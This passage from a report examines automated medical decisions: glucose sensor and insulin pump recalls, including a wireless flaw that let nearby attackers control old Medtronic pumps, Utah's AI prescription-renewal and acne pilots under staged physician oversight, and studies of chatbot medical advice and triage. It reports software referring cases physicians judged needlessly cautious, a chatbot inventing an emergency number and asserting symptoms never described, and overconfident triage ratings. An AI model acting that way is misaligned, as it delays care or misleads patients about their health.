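These figures do not show that the sensors caused every injury or death. Abbott called the events "potentially associated" with the fault, and the FDA wrote only that they were associated with it. People with diabetes can become dangerously ill even when their sensor works. The totals also cannot measure the risk of automated dosing, because neither notice separates people whose sensor controlled a pump from people who read the sensor's number and chose their own dose.

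The dispute over the death of Michael Ford, a 68-year-old Californian who died a week before the warning, shows how difficult it can be to establish a cause. According to the charity Patient Safety Learning's summary of NBC News reporting, his son and full-time carer followed medical guidance and gave him fast-acting carbohydrates after a low-glucose alert. In a lawsuit filed by McCune Law Group, the plaintiff alleges that the sensor read 68 mg/dL when Ford's glucose was 551, and that the sugar contributed to his fatal cardiac arrest. Abbott did not include the death in its count. The sensor came from a recalled lot, but its serial number was not on the recall list. According to Medical Brief, Abbott replied that the fault did not affect every sensor in a lot and that not every adverse event was related to the recall.

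If the allegation is correct, having a person make the decision did not protect Ford, because his son relied on the same false reading an automated pump would have used. A finger-prick test would probably have exposed the error. Abbott and the FDA tell users to check with a blood glucose meter whenever a reading does not match their symptoms or expectations.

### Faults in pumps and apps

The largest injury counts in recent pump recalls come from faults that interrupt insulin. Some Tandem Mobi pumps can falsely detect a blockage and stop insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts delivery. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by October 28, 2026, according to Newsroom America (2026), which republished the substance of an FDA notice. Insulet, the maker of the Omnipod 5, recalled pods that could deliver too little insulin, possibly without an alarm, and reported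 476 serious injuries and no deaths. A speaker fault in another Tandem pump, the t:slim X2, could also stop delivery. ACP's *Diabetes devices recalled, generics approved* (2025) lists 700 adverse events and 59 injuries for that fault.

A clinician who approved every dose would not have prevented these failures, because the insulin did not reach the patient even if the dose was correct. Clear alarms, spare supplies and a patient who knows what to do are more useful. Alarms are only a partial answer, since the Mobi's problem was false alarms and the faulty pods might not sound one at all.

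Other faults affected the dosing decision itself. *FDA recall Z-0232-2026* describes a defect in Control-IQ+, a newer version of Tandem's algorithm, that could trigger an unexpected correction dose when the pump was paired with the Dexcom G7 sensor. The recall began in August 2025 and covered 122,958 units, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026*. The FDA placed it in Class II, one step below the most serious category. A separate Class I recall covered only 85 units. In that case, the software could misinterpret a patient's glucose trend after a gap in the sensor data and give too much or too little insulin, according to the recall database ItsRecalled. The FDA record says users should turn Control-IQ+ off at once and keep using the pump, which then delivers insulin at the rates programmed for the patient. Patients can therefore still receive insulin when the automation fails, provided someone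 has noticed the fault.

Entering information by hand can go wrong too. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) concerns a fault in the iPhone app that occurred when a user magnified a number field while tapping a digit on the keyboard.

### The MiniMed security recall

An unauthorised person may be able to control an insulin pump that accepts wireless commands. In June 2019 the American manufacturer Medtronic recalled its older MiniMed 508 and MiniMed Paradigm pumps because an unauthorised person nearby could potentially connect to one. According to the FDA recall record, that person could change the pump's settings and control its insulin delivery. Extra insulin could cause severely low blood sugar, and stopping the insulin could lead to ketoacidosis.

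About 4,000 American patients were using the affected pumps, according to ACP's *Cybersecurity warning issued for certain insulin pumps* (2019). Medtronic could not update the pumps' software, so replacing them was the only lasting remedy. The FDA's *Certain Medtronic MiniMed Insulin Pumps Have Potential Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) advised patients to switch to models with better protection, and Medtronic supplied alternatives.

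According to AACE's *FDA issues warning* (2019), the FDA knew of no confirmed reports of harm to patients. But an FDA official quoted by the trade magazine 24x7 called the risk significant if nobody addressed it. The lack of reports is reassuring but not conclusive, because people who take insulin sometimes have unexplained low blood sugar and might not suspect hacking. An attacker also had to be near the patient, which limited the danger because one person could not easily attack thousands of pumps at once.

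A clinician reviewing stored data might notice strange doses at the next appointment, but only after the patient had received them, so protection against this kind of attack has to be built into the pump. Medtronic later also recalled all the remote controllers for these pumps, in a Class I recall reported by the journalist Jill McKeon. It wrote to pump customers again in January 2023, which suggests that some people were still using the old models more than three years after the first warning.

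Newer pumps have to meet stricter expectations. The FDA now has a device class for pumps that work with outside controllers. RegDataLab's *510(k) K253074* gives the definition, which includes communicating "reliably and securely" with other devices. Since 2023, US law has also required makers of new connected devices to plan for security flaws. Some newer pumps can be repaired without being replaced. When a software fault in the Tandem Mobi stopped insulin delivery in 2025, Tandem told customers to install an update, according to MedTech Dive. The company had reported four serious injuries by then, and the update could help only customers who installed it.

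## Prescribing by AI in Utah

Doctronic, a New York start-up, has built software to decide whether a patient should keep taking a drug. This is a broader decision than adjusting doses within settings a clinician has chosen, as an insulin pump does. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which the software would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. The state hoped to reduce missed doses, hospital visits and costs, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026).

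State law normally reserves prescribing for licensed professionals. Utah made an exception through its regulatory sandbox, which waives certain laws for limited, monitored trials. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). Despite the word "Draft" in the title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. It runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to 12 more. Either the office or Doctronic can end it at any time.

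### How a renewal works

Suppose the 62-year-old woman who takes lisinopril lives in Utah and uses the service.

1. She creates an account, and an outside company verifies her identity.
2. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug, the dose and the name, and checks that the name is hers.
3. The software looks up her prescription history in Surescripts, an electronic prescribing network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician.
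4. A chatbot asks why she takes the drug, how well it works, and whether she has side effects, allergies, new illnesses or recent blood tests. It also asks about her other drugs and supplements.
5. The software compares her answers with clinical guidelines. It then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or refers her to a physician.

She could mention the ibuprofen she takes for her knee at step 4, and the software should then recognise the interaction. But she may not think of an over-the-counter painkiller as one of her medications, and her prescription history is unlikely to include it. A physician who asked the same question might get the same incomplete answer, although one who saw her limp would have a reason to ask again. Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave a similar example in Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. Patients who come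 in for a renewal may mention a headache or a rash, and the clinician must work out whether the drug is causing it.

The software cannot start a new drug or change a dose. The patient can ask for a human review at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI system. Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and where they can complain. These disclosures do not include the reasons for the AI's decision. The state exempted the software from a rule requiring telehealth providers to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. Doctronic has to log each step of the decision, but the patient's own doctor may never learn what the patient told the chatbot.

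The list of eligible drugs has 192 entries, including vitamins, antacids, antidepressants, birth control, steroids and blood thinners. Both lisinopril and ibuprofen are on the list. It excludes controlled substances, injected drugs and short courses of antibiotics.

### When physicians review the renewals

The agreement sets out three phases of physician review. In phase one, a physician must approve every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. This phase covers the first 250 patients in total, whatever drugs they take. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, citing Politico, instead describes it as covering the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication, which would require 2,250 reviews across the list's nine classes. Because the agreement uses a single count, some drugs may enter phase two before a physician has reviewed any renewals of them.

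In April 2026 the state wrote that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before phase one can end, so reaching 250 patients is not enough by itself. The agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the software and how many requests the software approves, but it sets no pass mark. The approval rate is a poor measure of safety, because software that approved every request would score 100 percent. The decision to move to the next phase therefore depends on the state's judgement, and outsiders cannot tell beforehand what result would prevent the move.

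In phase two, physicians review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, but only after the software has issued it. The agreement sets no deadline for these reviews, though the state has said they must happen soon after. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10 percent sample in phase two, which would be a much weaker check than the company agreed to. Under the agreement, sampling begins in phase three, when physicians check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month and analyse the referred cases every quarter.

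Physicians were still approving every renewal in Doctronic's pilot in July, when Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported that the company expected to move to full automation soon. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, still described a physician's approval as compulsory. Physicians therefore approved renewals for at least the pilot's first nine months, and its results come from software working with a physician. Early coverage wrongly suggested that phase three had already begun. Becker's wrote that AI was renewing prescriptions "without physician involvement", and Straight Arrow News made a similar claim.

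### The 99.2 percent figure

Doctronic promotes the renewal service in its *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* by stating that clinicians agreed with its software's treatment plans in 99.2 percent of 500 cases. The company also used the figure in its application to the state. The figure comes from a study of urgent-care telehealth visits, and both of Doctronic's founders were among the study's authors.

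The plans matched in about 496 cases, but the software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81 percent, or about 405. So in at least 91 cases, the researchers counted the plans as matching although the diagnoses differed. That can be reasonable, since two doctors may disagree about whether a patient has a cold or mild flu and both recommend rest and fluids, but it makes agreement on the plan an easy test to pass. When experts reviewed the cases with different diagnoses, they judged the software's performance better in 36.1 percent.

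Even a perfect score in urgent care would be little evidence of how well the software handles renewals. An urgent-care patient needs a plan for a new complaint, while someone renewing a prescription may feel well and already have a plan. The software's main task in a renewal is therefore to find the occasional reason to stop or change the prescription. High agreement is weak evidence that it can do this, because most renewals are probably safe. A useful test would include enough patients with a new stomach ulcer, failing kidneys or an interacting drug to measure how often the software detects these problems.

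### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the rest to a physician, for example because the patient needed a blood test. The published percentages correspond to the following numbers per 1,000 requests.

| Software's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
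| Renew: 720 | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
| Refer: 280 | 193 | 87 (thought the software too cautious) |

A second physician then reviewed the cases where the first wanted more information, and usually thought it unnecessary. According to Fierce Healthcare, at least one of the two physicians approved the renewal in 97 percent of the cases where the software had recommended it. In about 22 of the 720 cases, neither would approve the renewal with the information available.

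The 97 percent figure is generous because a second physician re-examined the software's recommendation only when the first had questioned it. That second review could only raise the score. If the first physician wrongly approved a renewal, perhaps because of automation bias, the case counted as a success. A fairer test would have two physicians judge every case separately, without seeing the software's answer.

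Both physicians also used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. They could notice a missing blood test, but not that the woman had forgotten to mention ibuprofen. The results are therefore a better measure of how well the software reasons from a patient's answers than of how much it finds out.

The physicians worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page on the pilot's progress, says Doctronic rated the cases in which physicians and software disagreed as carrying no more than a "minor-to-moderate" risk. The state has begun an independent review. About three months into the pilot, it reported that neither the company nor the public had notified it of any serious safety incident. That is encouraging, but physicians had approved every renewal, so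 the lack of incidents cannot show what would have happened without them. The office's page also says that outside testers found weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system.

The 87 cases in which physicians found the software too cautious also matter because each may mean a delay. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. This would probably help some patients, but it could also let more unsafe renewals through. The earlier reviews would also then apply to a version of the software no longer in use. State officials seem aware of the trade-off. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that they welcomed the caution and wrote that they "aren't rushing" to reduce it.

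### The licensing board's call for suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, an advisory body to the state, learned of the pilot only after it had begun. On April 20, 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend it immediately. They gave clinical reasons for reassessing each refill and argued that people with medical training should review every such proposal before it takes effect.

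The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the state had no financial interest in the outcome. They mainly argued that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician still approved every renewal.

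That is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger. It does not answer the board's objection to refills without a clinician's reassessment, because the pilot is meant to lead to such refills. Once phase two begins, the state will need a different argument, presumably based on the phase one results. The officials invited the board to examine those results with them. In its proposal, the company had promised from the start to share them with the board, which makes the failure to consult the board before launch harder to defend.

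The dispute is partly about who should judge the evidence. According to Perrone, the programme is overseen by a board of five AI specialists, none of whom is a doctor. In May, the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) supported the call for suspension. The state continued the pilot but later set up a joint working group with the licensing board.

### Should the software see the patient's medical record?

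Whether the software will miss a change in the patient's condition, as the board fears, depends largely on which records it has access to. Surescripts can show which drugs a patient has obtained. A doctor's electronic record may also contain the woman's kidney tests, her blood pressure, a new diagnosis, or a hospital letter telling her to stop taking lisinopril. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 6, 2026) considers three ways to handle this gap.

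- **Require the record.** Doctronic could renew a drug only after retrieving the patient's record or, if it could not, after the patient had a free video appointment with a clinician.
- **Encourage access.** Doctronic would have to recommend retrieving the record or having the appointment, but the patient could refuse both. The company would record the reason.
- **Change nothing.** The pilot would continue with the prescription history and the patient's own answers.

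The office recommended the second option. It argued that a strict requirement would exclude the people who most need the service, and cited an estimate that 22.1 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also pointed out that ordinary renewals are often approved with little information. Busy clinicians approve them from a queue, and telehealth doctors may never see earlier records. Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's authorisation.

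The comparison with existing care is fair, and the office acknowledged its limits. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her. The memorandum also concedes that long-term records are most useful for managing chronic disease, the care Doctronic's patients need.

The argument about exclusion is weaker. Under the first option, someone without a doctor could still have used the service by accepting the free appointment. That option would have excluded only people whose records were unavailable and who refused to talk to a clinician, probably far fewer than 22.1 percent.

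The office also reasoned that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which records matter most, including those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memorandum itself calls kidney tests relevant, and statins, cholesterol drugs for which it calls liver tests relevant. It also includes lisinopril, which requires similar checks. The office relied on physician review in phase one as a further safeguard, but that review is temporary.

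The office proposed stronger conditions for some riskier drugs. It wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. Patients on three named blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding, recent painkillers and planned operations before every refill, and any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. They would also need current laboratory results and a physician visit after about 90 days, then a review twice a year. Patients on chlorthalidone, another blood-pressure drug, would need a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. The memorandum proposes no such test for lisinopril. HealthDay later reported that the state had dropped two drugs from the list.

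These conditions address the board's concern more fully than the recommended option does. They require a clinician and a laboratory result where a patient's answers are least sufficient, and leave simpler renewals to the software.

### Liability and later changes

Michelle Mello of Stanford, writing in JAMA Health Forum, found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if a prescribing error injures a patient. The contract preserves an injured patient's right to seek legal remedies and makes the company responsible for operating and monitoring the software. But it also protects clinicians from professional discipline if their only part in a renewal was to be its named prescriber. A patient could therefore receive a prescription in the name of a clinician who made no decision about it.

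According to Becker's Hospital Review, Doctronic obtained malpractice insurance that holds the software to a physician's standard. That insurance would be of little use to an injured patient if the company's terms of service defeated the claim. The terms stated that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In its memorandum, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for claims about renewals.

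Mello also warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool first faced. Doctronic has already discussed making its software less cautious, and its founders hope to add injected drugs for diabetes and weight loss once they have shown that the system is safe. A good record with lisinopril tablets would not show that the software can manage those drugs, so each addition would need its own evidence.

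### The case from access and cost

Supporters of the pilot argue that the present system also harms patients. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal to the state. New patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment. At launch, Doctronic charged $4 for a renewal, compared with $39 for one of its video visits. The software is also available at night and in several languages. A woman with a week's supply of lisinopril left could benefit from the lower price and easier access even if the software were no better than a hurried doctor.

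The size of the benefit is harder to establish. The office cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medication as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that difficulty in obtaining prescriptions accounts for about 30 percent of the problem. But he included patients who cannot afford their drugs, and a faster renewal would not help them. Others stop because they have side effects or feel well. The service also requires an existing prescription and regular visits to a clinician, so it is more useful to people between doctors than to those who have never had one.

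Utah's emergency refills can cover 30 days or the quantity last dispensed, and the office treats them as a precedent for renewals based on limited information. Because some patients who run out can already get a temporary supply this way, AI would probably help less than if the only alternative were no medicine.

After about three months, the state did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, because it had scheduled most measurements for later phases. Phase one can test whether the system is convenient for patients, but not whether it saves physicians time, as promised, because a physician still reads every case. The founders are much more confident than this evidence justifies. Oskowitz told Politico that the system was "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but the agreement does not require a comparison group of patients whose doctors renew prescriptions in the usual way.

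### Nolla's acne prescriptions

On October 5, 2026, a second company in the sandbox, Nolla Health, began offering prescriptions that no clinician had previously written. Adults in Utah with mild or moderate acne scan their face with Nolla's app and enter their medical history. The software grades the acne, chooses among eight creams, gels and similar treatments, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. It cannot prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug.

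Unlike Doctronic's software, Nolla's has no earlier diagnosis from a doctor to rely on. It could, for instance, mistake rosacea, which also causes red bumps on the face, for acne. But its errors are likely to do less harm than Doctronic's, because a wrongly renewed blood thinner can kill a patient. A wrong acne cream may irritate the skin for a few weeks. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, said that the most likely side effects were redness, dryness and peeling.

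The two companies' stages of review are similar.

| Stage | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Physician approves before issue | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews every case afterwards | Next 1,000 patients, no set interval | Next 400 patients, weekly |
| Physician reviews a sample | 5 to 10 percent, monthly | At least 10 percent, monthly |

According to The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*, Nolla's first stage lasts four weeks and must cover at least 100 patients, and two physicians must approve each prescription. These conditions set a minimum time and number of patients, but no limit on errors. HealthDay reports that two other companies in the sandbox need written approval from regulators before they reduce human oversight.

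Nolla was also the first company to meet the licensing board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. These steps address part of the board's complaint about Doctronic. John Whyte of the American Medical Association still objects, saying that AI should have to meet the same high standards as humans if it practises medicine alone, and that he doubts it can. Nolla charges about $5 a month for the app, plus about $50 for custom-mixed medicine, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300.

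### What staged review can detect

If physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error, the true error rate may still be above zero, because rare errors may not appear in a small sample by chance. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean record is usually defined as the one at which this chance is 5 percent. That rate is approximately 3 divided by *n*.

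| Cases reviewed without a serious error | True rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 100 (Nolla, first stage) | 3% |
| 250 (Doctronic, first phase) | 1.2% |
| 500 (Nolla, first two stages) | 0.6% |
| 1,250 (Doctronic, first two phases) | 0.24% |

A rate of 1.2 percent would mean 120 serious errors in every 10,000 renewals. The true rate could be far lower, but 250 cases without a serious error are too few to establish that. A limit of 3 percent may be tolerable for acne creams, since few errors would be serious, but 1.2 percent would be alarming for blood thinners.

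The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognise every serious error. If they notice only half, finding none in 250 cases is compatible with a true rate of about 2.4 percent. They may miss an error caused by something the patient never mentioned.

Pooling all the drugs can also leave too little evidence about the dangerous ones. Five of the 192 entries on Doctronic's list are blood thinners or other drugs that prevent clots. If the 250 patients each renewed one drug and were spread evenly over the list, only six or seven would be taking one of those five. Seven cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to 35 percent. In practice, some drugs are prescribed far more often than others, so a few may get plenty of review and many almost none. Counting 250 cases for each class, as Politico described, would have produced much better evidence about the dangerous drugs.

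The later spot-checks are better at finding repeated faults than at protecting individual patients. With a 10 percent random sample, any one bad prescription has a one-in-ten chance of reaching a reviewer. If the same fault produces 10 bad prescriptions in a month, the sample has about a 65 percent chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of including at least one. With 29 bad prescriptions, the chance rises to 95 percent. At the 5 percent minimum in Doctronic's agreement, the chance of including at least one of 10 is 40 percent.

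The protection is also limited because a patient with a 30-day renewal may have taken every tablet before a monthly review finds the mistake. Reviewers could improve their chances of finding mistakes by checking all renewals of the riskiest drugs and a smaller share of the rest. This would take little extra time if few patients use the riskiest drugs. Reviewers could also phone some of the sampled patients to ask what else they are taking, since the record of the conversation won't contain answers the software failed to obtain.

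## Chatbots used by patients on their own

Anyone with a phone can describe a symptom to ChatGPT or a similar chatbot and get medical advice that no clinician has checked. The software in Utah is meant to send prescriptions to pharmacies, but these chatbots cannot, so their advice takes effect only if the patient follows it. That advice can still determine whether a clinician becomes involved at all. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on how to test such chatbots, cites a poll in which 32 percent of American adults had used one for health information in the past year. Of those, 41 percent said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

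### The Oxford study

In a randomised study published in Nature Medicine in February 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether chatbots help people with that decision. Doctors wrote 10 medical scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, each with details of the person's symptoms, history and lifestyle. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in Britain and asked some of them to work through a scenario with an LLM (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R).

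CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that the control group could use any method they would normally use at home, mostly Google. Everyone had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, such as treating the problem at home or calling an ambulance. A panel of doctors had decided the right course of action beforehand.

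The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, with no member of the public involved. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters story, reports the results.

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than the control group.

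Most of the models' diagnostic knowledge never reached the people using them, but poor communication explains less of the bad advice on what to do. Even with the full scenario, the models chose the wrong course of action in about 44 percent of cases, and involving a person lowered accuracy by only about 12 percentage points. Many people would therefore have received bad advice even if communication had been perfect.

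### What people left out and what they misread

The researchers studied about 30 of the conversations in detail. In roughly half, the mistake seemed to come from the user, who had entered too little information or left out the most relevant symptoms. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, told the chatbot about "severe stomach pains" that had lasted an hour, and the chatbot suggested indigestion. The participant had not said where the pain was or how often it came, details that would probably have led to the right diagnosis.

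Small differences in wording also changed the chatbot's advice. Two participants had the same scenario, a haemorrhage on the surface of the brain, and both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One described the "worst headache ever", and the chatbot correctly advised going to hospital. The other called the headache "terrible", and the chatbot advised lying down in a dark room. A doctor could have asked how the headache compared with earlier ones and whether it had come on suddenly.

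Participants also struggled to tell good suggestions from bad ones, which chatbots often mixed in one answer, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026). So a participant could receive the right diagnosis and still settle on a wrong one. Some answers contained made-up information, including an emergency phone number with too few digits to be real.

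Bean doubts that users should have to know which symptoms to highlight, and thinks chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do. OpenAI told the New York Times that its current models are about six times more likely to ask such questions than the model studied, which the company has since withdrawn. This is encouraging, but the figure is OpenAI's own and does not measure whether the models ask the right questions.

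The study also used invented illnesses. Ethan Goh, who leads a group at Stanford that evaluates medical AI, pointed out that people may talk differently about their own health. This could bias the results in either direction, because someone in real pain knows where it hurts but does not have notes in which a doctor has already put the important facts.

A chatbot can fail to ask for relevant medical information. In *AI clinical judgment is what AI chatbots still lack*, Lazarus (2026) describes using the Utah prescribing platform's chatbot as a patient. He is a 72-year-old psychiatrist with chronic kidney disease and low iron stores, and he wanted to know whether he needed more tests. The chatbot explained some plausible causes but did not ask which drugs he took, whether he was tired or whether he had lost weight. It then recommended a $39 video visit "given your symptoms", although he had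 not described any. This is a single conversation reported by a critic of the platform's pilot, and the pilot's renewal interview does cover other drugs.

A study at Google suggests that designing a chatbot to gather information helps. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared two chatbots built on the same LLM, in 866 conversations with 802 American adults. One had only minimal instructions. The other collected the patient's clinical details, explained what to expect from an upcoming appointment, and drew up a list of questions for the clinician. Patients rated the second chatbot higher, as did clinicians who did not know which chatbot they were rating. However, the study does not show that such a chatbot would be safe for people who never make an appointment, because the aim was to improve appointments.

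### The triage test of ChatGPT Health

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care, and under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient needs. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing its triage. At the time, ChatGPT Health ran on a small model, GPT-5 mini, in its "thinking" mode.

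For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care, and whether the message included misleading reassurance or alarm, often from a friend or relative. In each of the 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct level, or two acceptable levels where the case was debatable.

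When only one level was correct, ChatGPT Health was most accurate at the middle levels of urgency. It was right in 93.0 percent of responses about patients who should see a doctor within weeks and 76.9 percent about those who should within 24 to 48 hours. For patients who could stay at home, it was right only 35.2 percent of the time and usually recommended an appointment they didn't need. In emergencies, it was right 48.4 percent of the time. In the remaining responses (33 of 64), it told someone who needed an emergency department to see a doctor in the next day or two.

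The 51.6 percent received wide press coverage, but it comes from just four vignettes about two conditions.

| Emergency vignette | Under-triaged, out of 16 responses |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 |
| Asthma attack, with measurements | 13 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with laboratory results | 5 |

The asthma patient was wheezing and had used his rescue inhaler four times without relief. ChatGPT Health identified his raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that he was not breathing well enough, but played it down because he could still speak in full sentences. In the ketoacidosis case, the laboratory results made the advice worse. Some responses described normal potassium and kidney values as reassuring even though the patient's blood was already becoming acidic. In a separate test of stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis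 and a tear in the aorta, none of ChatGPT Health's 128 responses under-triaged the patient. It seems to have been weaker at emergencies that become dangerous as they develop than at those with a textbook presentation.

Misleading reassurance or alarm made changes in the advice more likely in debatable cases. The recommended level of care shifted in 13.3 percent of these responses with such a comment and 3.3 percent without one. Girish Nadkarni, a co-author, told Fox News in *ChatGPT could miss your serious medical emergency, new study suggests* that when a relative called the problem nothing serious, the system became nearly 12 times more likely to downplay it. This overstates the result, because the figure of 11.7 is an odds ratio for a shift in either direction, and only 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care.

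The researchers also tested the chatbot's route to a human being, a banner that is supposed to direct people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when he described only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood results, which have no bearing on the danger he was in. Across 14 versions of such cases, it appeared in only 4.

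### Disputes over the 51.6 percent

OpenAI welcomed independent research but said that the test did not reflect typical use of the product and that the company keeps updating the model, according to NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns Of Safety Risks*. In July 2026 the company rolled out Health in ChatGPT, a dedicated space where users can share medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*), so the January results describe an early version.

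Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues in Australia examined the first objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026). The Mount Sinai prompt had required the model to answer with a single letter from A to D, use only the information in the message, and ask no clarifying questions. The Australian researchers gave the same 60 vignettes to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also rewrote the vignettes as messages a patient might send, keeping the same facts, and let the models answer some of them in ordinary prose. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 then converted the prose answers into letters. On the four emergency vignettes, the rate of under-triage depended heavily on the format.

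| Input and answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer in the required format | 16.7% |
| Patient-style message, answer in prose | 50.0% |
| Patient-style message, one-letter answer | 20.8% |

None of the prose answers told a patient in an emergency to wait for days. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones immediately, being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient could not check them. The scoring counted this as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers without seeing the scores considered this kind of advice appropriate and safe.

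The 51.6 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in use. But the Australian results do not show that it triages emergencies reliably, because the researchers could not get access to it in their region and tested other models. An earlier version of their paper claimed that natural conversation fixed the models' triage, but they withdrew the general claim when a fuller test did not support it. The models had trouble in every format with the asthma patient described by symptoms alone. Even with the original prompt, the newer models sent him to the emergency department only 4 times out of 12.

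Part of the disagreement is medical. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that no experienced clinician would delay care for the patients ChatGPT Health under-triaged, but the Australian team's reviewer did not think the asthma patient necessarily needed to go to an emergency department immediately. Because 28 of the 33 under-triaged responses were about asthma, most of the reported under-triage depends on whether that patient needed emergency care immediately.

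Conditional advice is also harder for patients to follow. "Go to the emergency department if your ketones are high" works for someone who owns a ketone meter, uses it and remembers the condition. The Oxford participants had trouble identifying the good advice in a mixed answer, so they might also have taken "be seen today" as permission to wait until evening. Fraile Navarro and colleagues want tests with scripted patient replies, so that a model could ask a follow-up question and change its advice based on the answer. Neither they nor the Mount Sinai team ran such a test.

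### Newer models and the first stage of diagnosis

More recent models generally do better, though results vary by model and specialty. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7 percent of its 150 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3 percent and Grok 4.1 in 13.3 percent. In high-risk cases, where an error does the most harm, the rates were higher, at 8, 16 and 22 percent respectively.

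*Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89.11 percent accuracy across six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. The models recognised most emergencies but often confused patients who needed a routine appointment with those who could stay at home. Half of the 50 vignettes were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50 percent.

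In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their confidence as high in 95.6 percent of cases. These included all 23 cases in which they under-triaged an emergency, so the ratings would not have warned a patient about those errors.

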